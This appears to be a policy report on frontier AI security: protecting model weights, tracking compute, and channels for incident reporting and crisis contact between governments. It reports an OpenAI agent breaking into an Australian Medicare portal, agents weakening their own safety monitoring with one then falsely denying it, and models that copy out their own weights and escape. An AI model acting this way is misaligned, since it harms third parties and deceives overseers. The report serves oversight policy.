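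The six months are still hypothetical because the parts that take longest to build do not exist yet. The actual build will take until 2028 at the earliest. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by then, and the SL5 Task Force thinks that, without a change of course, AI systems will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

### A model that turns out to be dangerous

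Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work. Holding back a release prevents the public from misusing a model, but it does not protect the weights from theft, because they stay on the company's machines under its existing security.

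If tests show that a finished model can plan and carry out attacks on power grids, the safest immediate response is to stop running it, because weights that nobody uses are far easier to guard than weights that hundreds of employees need every day. Staff could delete the spare copies and late checkpoints, encrypt one remaining copy, store it on disconnected drives in a vault, and split the key among several people.

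If the company wants to keep using the model, it could limit access to a handful of people, require two of them to approve each operation, lower the limit on outgoing data and disconnect the machines from the internet. These steps are worth taking, and a prepared company could take most of them in days, but they would not change the building, the chips or the vetting of the people who still have access. The security team should also search its logs for earlier copying, though finding none would be weak evidence that a state's best hackers had not copied the weights, since they may have been in the network since before Monday.

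Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes that the US departments of defence or energy build small pilot sites with enough computing power to run a frontier model but not to train one. If a developer found that a finished model needed much stronger protection, it could move the model to one of these "emergency" secure facilities. Engineers would also use the sites to test parts of SL5 and train staff, and government clients would run sensitive work there in the meantime.

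This makes good use of the fact that running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. It also fits the experience of COVID-19, when the quickest results came from teams that were already at work. A site with regular users would have vetted staff and tested equipment before an emergency, whereas people opening an unused bunker would have to find out during one whether the doors and software worked.

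A pilot site could not undo an earlier theft, and the original company would still have to delete its own copies. The transfer would be an attractive target for thieves, so the company and the site would need to rehearse it. They would also need to confirm beforehand that the model runs on the site's chips and agree on who controls it after the move. The site could run out of space if two developers needed it at once. But if these issues were settled, activating the site might take days or weeks, compared with years for one started from scratch.

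The pilots are also the affordable part of Nevo's plan. Full-scale SL5 data centres, which the government would own and run with private partners, would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, envisages the whole programme as a sprint of two to three years, so even a facility meant for emergencies would have to be built before one begins.

### The price in research speed

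Strong security slows research. Rosen told the Financial Times that companies would have to isolate their systems, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict what employees can see. These measures could hold back the development of new models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Under the draft standard, researchers could not write and run code interactively next to the weights, because somebody would have to test and sign every program first. That rule would also apply to people who study a model's internal workings to make it safer.

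Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the damage by allowing faster work elsewhere on the isolated network, where AI systems could write and run experiments in confined environments without a full human review of the code. This would help most at a company where AI already does much of the research.

Whether SL5 is worth the slower research depends partly on what a company stands to lose. Suppose the company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and SL5 slows its research by a fifth while the rival continues at full speed. The lead would disappear in two and a half years, whereas a thief who copied the weights could erase most of it in an afternoon.

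That argument should appeal to companies, yet they have not reached SL4. Nevo gives two reasons. A company bears only a fraction of the harm that a stolen or sabotaged model could cause, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, concludes that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". If all American companies had to meet the same requirement, none would fall behind the others by spending on security, but they could still fall behind foreign competitors.

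Nevo proposes building the tools now and deciding later whether to use them, which does not in itself slow research. This is also the strongest argument for the Task Force's approach. The companies would pay for construction early but accept the daily inconvenience only when a model justified it. Many of the same barriers would also give some protection against a model that tries to copy itself out, though the March draft does not yet include measures designed specifically for that threat.

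### When nobody needs to steal the weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and security cannot protect weights that are already public. The best open-weight models are generally some months behind the best closed ones, although *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* judges the Chinese model GLM 5.3 to be as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Securing a closed model therefore keeps its abilities from others for only a limited time. If an open model with the same dangerous ability will appear in eight months, and SL5, the top level of protection, takes six months to activate, SL5 will be useful for only two months. Those two months could still matter a great deal if defenders use them to repair the software that the model can attack, or if the model is speeding up AI research.

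Competitors can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, they send a model many thousands of requests and train their own on the answers. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of high-risk skills. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

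Anthropic makes distillation harder by showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning and by paraphrasing some of the text the model writes between steps of a task. When its researchers trained other models on the altered transcripts, the gains in coding and cyber skills were clearly smaller, but the results for biology were mixed. The company describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

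Distillation requires access to a model's answers and usually produces a weaker copy. An outsider cannot distil a model that a company uses only internally, so a spy who wants that model has to steal the weights, recruit an insider or learn how the company made it. Thiergart and colleagues include research methods and software among the assets that SL5 should protect, but an employee who understands a method can take it to a competitor without copying a file.

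## Knowing where computing power is and what it is used for

A thief who has copied a model's weights still needs chips to run them, and so does a model that has copied itself. Chips are easier to find than files because they are bulky and expensive, few companies make them, and they use a lot of electricity. Someone probably knows where most of the world's AI chips are. Officials searching for an escaped copy need that information within hours.

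Three kinds of record would help overseers. An ownership record shows which company owns each large group of chips, and so whom to contact. A location record gives the building and the country, which determine whose courts can order access. A job log lists the large jobs that ran on the chips, who ordered them and when. Only the log can show whether a suspicious rental was made by an escaped model or by a studio rendering a film.

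Officials need all three because the owner of a data centre is often not its user. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user.

During a crisis, a government could learn much about current computing power and its uses by contacting five companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world total passed 15 million "H100 equivalents" by January 2026, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The 29% held by others equals more than four million H100s, and running a stolen model would take only a tiny fraction of that. The world total is an estimate drawn from financial reports and analysts, because exact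 sales figures are often unavailable.

Past uses of computing power are much harder to determine. A finished job leaves little behind except logs and an electricity bill, and chips that trained a dangerous model look the same afterward as chips that ran a chatbot. In the escaped-copy case, the rental is six days old, so the provider probably still has the log. But officials might also ask whether anyone else has trained a similar model in the past year, and providers may have deleted those records. An early order to stop deleting logs would preserve the remaining records.

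### Checking South Africa's nuclear history

Nuclear inspectors have had to check a history of this kind after the fact. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. On 30 October, it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a first declaration of its nuclear material. The agency's inspectors could measure everything declared, but to find out whether anything was missing, they had to work out how much highly enriched uranium, the kind used in weapons, the country had ever produced.

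They could do this only because South Africa had kept records for longer than the five years the rules required. Many went back to the mid-1970s and "fortunately, had not been destroyed", according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). The records included registers of what went into and came out of the pilot enrichment plant, and its electricity consumption since 1980. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American government laboratory, inspectors recall recreating 15 years of operations with hand calculators. Specialists also dated samples of the ink and paper to check that nobody had forged the records.

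In their first report, in September 1992, the inspectors found no evidence that anything was missing, but the uranium accounts did not balance. One likely reason was that managers had not carefully measured the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, because it was worth little. In February 1993 the director of the CIA still had "some concerns about the accuracy" of the declaration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*.

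In September 1993, after almost two years, 22 missions and more than 150 inspections, the IAEA judged South Africa's declared amount of highly enriched uranium consistent with the records (*The Denuclearization of Africa*, 1993). *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) recounts that inspectors then spent years more measuring small quantities in thousands of waste drums, and the inventory rose slightly.

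Site visits could not replace the records. In 1992 the team visited Vastrap, a target range in the Kalahari Desert, saw a metal shed with a concrete floor, and reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap for underground tests, though it never used them. The president revealed the weapons programme in March 1993. One inspector recalls that the team would otherwise have had to raise the matter, because South Africa had made more highly enriched uranium than it could explain by the needs of its research reactor. An AI company that could not account for a large share of its computing time would face the same kind of question.

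Inspectors could test South Africa's uranium because the country cooperated fully and the uranium still existed, but they could not test computing time that somebody used last year. Although software can search millions of log entries in minutes, electronic logs are easier to forge than 15 years of paperwork. Computing providers could guard against forgery by giving an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's log. If anyone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match its fingerprint. This costs very little, but it protects only the logs made after providers start doing it.

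### The rules so far

The United States briefly had a rule that covered parts of all three records. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At perfect efficiency, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

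The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster capable of 10²⁰ a second | Report training and clusters to the Commerce Department | Ended January 2025 |
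| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB-53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's | Starts January 2027 |
| US rule on remote access to chips | 12 million units of processing performance for customers based in China and certain other countries | Obtain an export licence | In force since 19 November 2026 |

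In the EU, developers have two weeks to notify the Commission after a model passes the threshold or after they learn that it will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission may hear about a model before it is finished. The state laws use the threshold mainly to decide which developers they cover.

No rule now in force gives a government a general list of where AI chips are. The EU's energy rules come closest, because they require data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their location and electricity use each year, but not the jobs they run.

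The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, says the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip export limits by renting the chips in a third country (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than the threshold to such customers. Data centres that work as a single system count together. Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

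The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule is a serious obstacle to very large training runs. It would do little about an escaped copy, which could run on far fewer chips, rented in a company's name from anywhere. But it gives data centre operators a strong reason to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers.

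### Why the records take years

Legal authority has come slowly. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud did not count as an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. From November 2023, a company headquartered in China needed a licence to receive them even at a site abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). But it could rent the same chips from someone else until November 2026. Closing that gap took four years, and it is not clear that a larger budget would have sped this up.

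Records are also of little use if each company fills them in differently. In May 2026 BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they could keep using certain chips for the time being, but it did not define the phrase (Holland & Knight, 2026). Categories of computing jobs are even harder to define. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log each job's chip hours, user and data, and separate work that makes AI more capable from work that does not. They admit they have no crisp definition of the difference. One difficulty is that a safety experiment may also teach a company how to build a better model.

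Under their proposal, each company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen think a company under pressure could cheat the basic version, for example by using computers it had not declared, but further measures could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic has already published some figures voluntarily in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Comparing companies would require them all to use the same categories and exchange rate between different chips.

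Cloud providers know who pays them, but the payer may be a shell company. Finding out who is behind it requires identity checks when the account opens, as at a bank, because the customer may have disappeared by the time of a crisis. A US rule from January 2026 already attaches customer-identity and remote-access safeguards to certain chip sales to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A provider could introduce better checks for new customers within months, but checking all its existing ones would take longer.

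### Chips that report their location

A trusted server could also help to verify a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. To make the chip appear closer, the smuggler would have to extract the key and use it on a device nearer the server, so the hardware has to protect the key.

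The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a location check on advanced chips that the United States exports. Nvidia has since developed optional software that uses security features already in its newer chips, so some installed chips might not need replacing, though older ones without a protected key would.

Epoch AI's growth figures show how quickly a feature in new chips would spread. The computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continues and nobody scraps old chips, the total stock also grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so two years after the feature arrives it is 2.5² = 6.25 times as large. Chips from before the feature then make up 1/6.25, or 16%, of the world's capacity, and the remaining 84% has the feature. The other rows show what happens if growth slows on the day the feature arrives.

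| Yearly growth in new capacity | Share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 1.5 times | 53% | 74% | 84% |
| None | 48% | 65% | 73% |

These shares apply only if every chipmaker takes part. If the feature went into only half of the new capacity, the 84% would fall to 42%. The timeline also starts only when chips with the feature leave the factory. If a law passed at the start of 2027 and engineers needed two years to change the design, the share would reach 84% in early 2031.

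Coverage of 84% would be useful for very large training runs, because anyone avoiding the feature would have to collect a great many ageing chips. It would help much less with an escaped copy, because the other 16% is every AI chip that existed when the feature arrived, which by early 2029 would equal more than 200 million H100s at the current rate of growth. A location check also does not show who is using a chip. If a company in Shenzhen rents a chip in Singapore, the chip will correctly report that it is in Singapore.

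### Frontier models below the threshold

Rules based on the number of training operations may no longer cover the models they were written for. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier, yet the training threshold in Executive Order 14110 would not have covered them if the order were still in force.

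Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion about regulation. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he said relying on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. It expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes it trains more efficiently.

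A lower threshold helps only for a while. If developers needed a third as much computing power each year as the year before to reach the same ability, that would offset a tenfold cut in about two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time they would cover more models that are harmless.

The problem is worse for international agreements. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that one plan would let researchers publish their methods because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. That plan fails if much smaller clusters are enough. The November rule has the same weakness, since a customer just under its limit could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a year. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may well have exceeded 10²⁶. That is a fair correction,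 but regulators also need to know about capable models that are not the largest.

One alternative is to measure the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but sees several drawbacks, including two that concern what loss measures and who holds the figure. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which a model learns skills such as writing code. Officials would also have to get the figure from the developer, whereas they can see a large data centre from the road.

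Rules could also apply to companies instead of models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A reporting rule based on a company's total computing would cover Anthropic however efficiently it trained each model. It could still miss a thief or a small company with an unusually good method. EU law offers another remedy by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as one with "systemic risk", the legal category that normally covers models above it.

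Compute records are becoming a worse way to decide which models are dangerous, but Kaplan's disclosure is a much weaker argument against recording where chips are. Responders looking for an escaped copy of a model need to know where it could be running now, regardless of how many operations went into training it. Job logs would also still show whether a company had suddenly moved most of its chips from serving customers to research.

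### Privacy and trade secrets

Cloud customers include hospitals, law firms and foreign governments, and a log of their computing jobs could expose their business. When a provider has agreed not to keep the text of a customer's conversations, Dean and Larsen would record only the amount of text. But amounts can also be revealing, since a competitor might guess from a sudden jump in a drug company's computing that the company had found something.

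A better protection is to leave the logs with the providers, who already keep much of this information for billing. The law could require them to keep it for, say, two years and let officials search it only with a legal order. This would delay responders by some hours in a crisis. They would also depend on the providers' honesty, which is another reason to give the daily fingerprints to somebody else.

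Most AI labs keep their training figures confidential. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's would hurt the company competitively, though he thought the subject too important to stay silent about. Companies could instead report their figures to a regulator in confidence. South Africa refused to show IAEA inspectors the shipping documents for some imported uranium, to protect its suppliers, but the inspectors completed their check using other records and samples. Inspectors of AI companies would have fewer physical samples to fall back on, so each withheld document would matter more.

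A central register could also help a spy or saboteur choose a target. Most of the added risk would come from a live record of which building holds which company's best model, and that record doesn't need to be kept with the list of buildings. The list alone would add little risk, because Epoch AI already publishes the locations of the largest data centres.

Location checks also raise the suspicion that a chip able to report its position might let a foreign government switch it off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks of this kind in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. A location check does not need an off switch, and the power to order a data centre to stop a job is a separate legal matter, but foreign buyers may not believe this. If enough of them turned to other suppliers, the record would have its largest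 gaps in the countries that American officials most wanted to monitor.

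## Reporting incidents and reaching the right people during one

Cloud providers can search their machines for an escaped model only after someone tells them one has escaped. An incident channel is an agreed route by which news of an AI failure reaches people who can act on it. The term covers arrangements with different purposes, and a government that has one may wrongly assume it has the others.

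| Arrangement | Purpose | Speed needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reporting | Builds a record that others can learn from | Weeks | People do not report, or nobody studies the reports |
| Urgent notification of a government | Lets officials act while they still can | Hours | The company waits for more facts, or the message reaches somebody without authority |
| Direct contact between rival states | Stops one government from mistaking another's accident for an attack | Minutes to hours | Nobody answers, or nobody believes the caller |

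Routine reports should be complete because investigators compare each one with hundreds of others, but an urgent notice must be sent quickly, so it will nearly always be incomplete. In September 2026, Australia received an urgent notice through an inbox meant for routine reports.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The table combines dates from that article and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

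| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
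| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. It told the agency it had no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. But the model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it until the agency fixed it.

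Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had ways to reach the government. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

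OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 am, at an address for public reports of security flaws, which staff checked once a day. It described a "security vulnerability", so staff handled it as one and spent several days checking that the flaw was real. This process is sensible for a tip from a stranger but was wrong for news that an AI company's agent had broken into a government system. The agency's procedures did not distinguish between the two.

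The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* reached a similar conclusion, finding the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed and tested its procedures well for malicious hackers, but not for novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

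### Which rules applied, and what was missing

No Australian rule clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone. Australia's cyber security law makes businesses report ransom payments to hackers, but otherwise relies largely on them to share information voluntarily. Its data breach scheme covers personal information and puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which in this case did not know about the breach. California's law applies to OpenAI but mostly covers incidents in which somebody is hurt. Any report under European rules would have gone to EU authorities in Brussels rather than to the Australian government.

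About 54 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach. For the next 29, OpenAI knew and the government did not, and the last nine passed inside the government. If the law had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have arrived around 15 August, 26 days sooner. A direct line to an official with authority could have saved most of the last nine days as well. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

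A failure of monitoring at OpenAI caused the largest part of the delay. A reporting channel could have removed most of the rest if it had come with an agreed expectation that companies report before they finish investigating. The wrong email address added much less delay.

A legal duty to report would not have guaranteed speed either. Services Australia had a duty, a recipient and a form to fill in, but it usually reported late. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25 it reported 165 of its own data breaches to the privacy regulator, 117 of them 50 or more days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's four weeks was quick by comparison.

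In November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, and *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the recommendation sets no start date. The government expects to bring in AI safety legislation in 2027, so a binding rule will arrive at least six months after the breach, even with an embarrassed government and both OpenAI and Anthropic saying they would welcome mandatory reporting.

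### What voluntary disclosure yields

OpenAI has disclosed a good deal voluntarily. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents…* (2026). It had also notified more than 100 organisations around the world. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

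Some of these disclosures are valuable because nobody outside the company could have made them. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI has also published cases that reflect badly on its controls. In October, according to ABC News, it described two in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

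A voluntary record is weak because each company decides what to look for and when to publish. OpenAI started its review only after Hugging Face had gone public. A regulator who counted published cases would conclude that OpenAI's agents are the worst behaved in the industry, when OpenAI may simply have searched hardest. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. That statement is useful because a regulator can infer almost nothing when a company publishes no cases and doesn't say whether it looked.

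### Deadlines in current law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, gives specific deadlines in days. California and New York set their deadlines in the laws themselves.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
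| EU AI Act and code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB-53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
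| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state government, which is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

These rules would do little to help officials in the hypothetical escaped-copy case, who have about a day. The code of practice counts a model copying out its own weights as a security breach, so the company would have five days to tell Brussels. California's law counts theft of the weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but an engineer two hours in would not yet know whether that had happened.

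The deadlines also depend on what the company knows. Under the European code, they start when the developer learns that its model was involved, which could be weeks after the damage if the case is confusing. A company with poor monitoring therefore has more time to report than one with good monitoring, unless another rule requires it to look for incidents.

The laws are better suited to building a record of incidents. California's emergency office must also accept reports from the public and, from 2027, publish an anonymised summary each year. If most states and countries adopted similar definitions, investigators could compare incidents across companies, as they already can with air accidents.

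The US federal government has relied on cooperation with AI companies. In September the White House announced an accord with them, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An accord can set up contacts faster than a statute can, but a company can stop sharing information when its lawyers advise it to, which is likely to happen in the most serious cases.

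### Hotlines that rang and hotlines that did not

Contact between rival governments matters during an AI incident because an accident can look like an attack. If the agent that broke into the Medicare portal had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese analysts would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might reasonably have suspected American spies. An early call from Washington could have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding if Chinese officials had answered and believed it.

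The usual model for a crisis hotline is the line between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet ambassador to the United States sent his messages home by telegram, and he later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Ruhl (2024) tells this story in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* to show how badly the superpowers needed a faster channel. They signed an agreement in June 1963, and a teleprinter link was working by the end of August.

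The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened about ten weeks after the two governments agreed to it in 1963, but learning to use it and agreeing on what to report took longer. Operators on both sides exchanged test messages around the clock, so they had almost four years of practice before the line's first serious use, during the Six-Day War in June 1967. The two governments did not agree until 1971 to tell each other immediately about nuclear accidents that could start a war. They took another eight years to settle in writing which accidents to report.

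Washington and Beijing have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their militaries since 2008, but having a line did not ensure that anyone would use it. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the fighter pilot and forcing the American crew to make an emergency landing at a Chinese base. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take their calls. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

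More phone lines would not have solved the problems in 2001 or 2023. The equipment worked in 2023, but American officials saw the hotline as a safety device that both sides should use most when relations were worst, while Chinese officials treated a conversation as something the other side had to earn. The silence in 2001 probably also had another cause, since officials may not have dared to speak before their leaders had agreed on a position.

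Crisis lines do sometimes appear to work. In 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, General Mark Milley reportedly used the military line to reassure his counterpart. Ruhl also points out that governments classify most such calls, so the failures that become public may make the lines seem less reliable than they are. But Milley had dealt with his counterpart before, and both men understood the fear he was calling about. An official calling about a runaway AI model might be speaking to a stranger about a problem that they don't both understand.

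### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI after more than two years without one, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. But each government published a statement saying the two countries would set up a communication channel for incidents.

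*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement, which promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese one, which says "AI incidents". "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing, but neither sentence defines "incidents", names the office that will answer, or specifies how quickly a government should call or whether it must report an accident at a private company.

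The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

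Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose filling these gaps with regular meetings of officials, technical experts and company representatives. Participants would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, write procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. The proposal is modeled on talks about accidents at sea that the two countries' militaries began in 1998. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

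The maritime talks are a slightly awkward model, because they were three years old when the planes collided near Hainan and did not get the American diplomats an answer. China also cancelled a round in 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Regular meetings make an answer more likely because the caller and the person who picks up will have met, but a government can still refuse to answer to show anger. An AI channel might survive a quarrel better if technical staff ran it and used it every week for small matters, because refusing a call would then break a routine that both sides relied on.

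### How long trust takes

A government can set up a telephone number, an email address and a duty officer in days, but getting people to report incidents honestly takes longer. The best-known example of how to do this comes from aviation.

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a programme for pilots to report such mistakes. Pilots had reason to hesitate to report, because the FAA could suspend their licences.

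The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had the expertise but no power to punish anyone, to run the system. It started in April 1976, sixteen months after the crash. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA agreed not to penalise pilots for most unintentional violations if they report them within ten days, but this does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and nearly 9,000 a month by the late 2010s.

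Trust explains only part of that growth, since there were also more flights and easier ways to report. Still, the basic protections took more than a year to design, and pilots could be sure of them only after watching colleagues report mistakes and keep their licences. A government that announced a confidential AI reporting system in the middle of a crisis could copy the rules in a week, but it would have no record of protecting people who reported.

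Anonymous incident reporting would be harder in AI than in aviation. One pilot among many thousands can stay anonymous, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a description of an unusual failure may immediately identify the company. Employees who report their own company are in an even weaker position. California's law forbids large developers from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic risks and requires them to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Staff will probably wait to see what happens to the first few people who use that channel before using it themselves.

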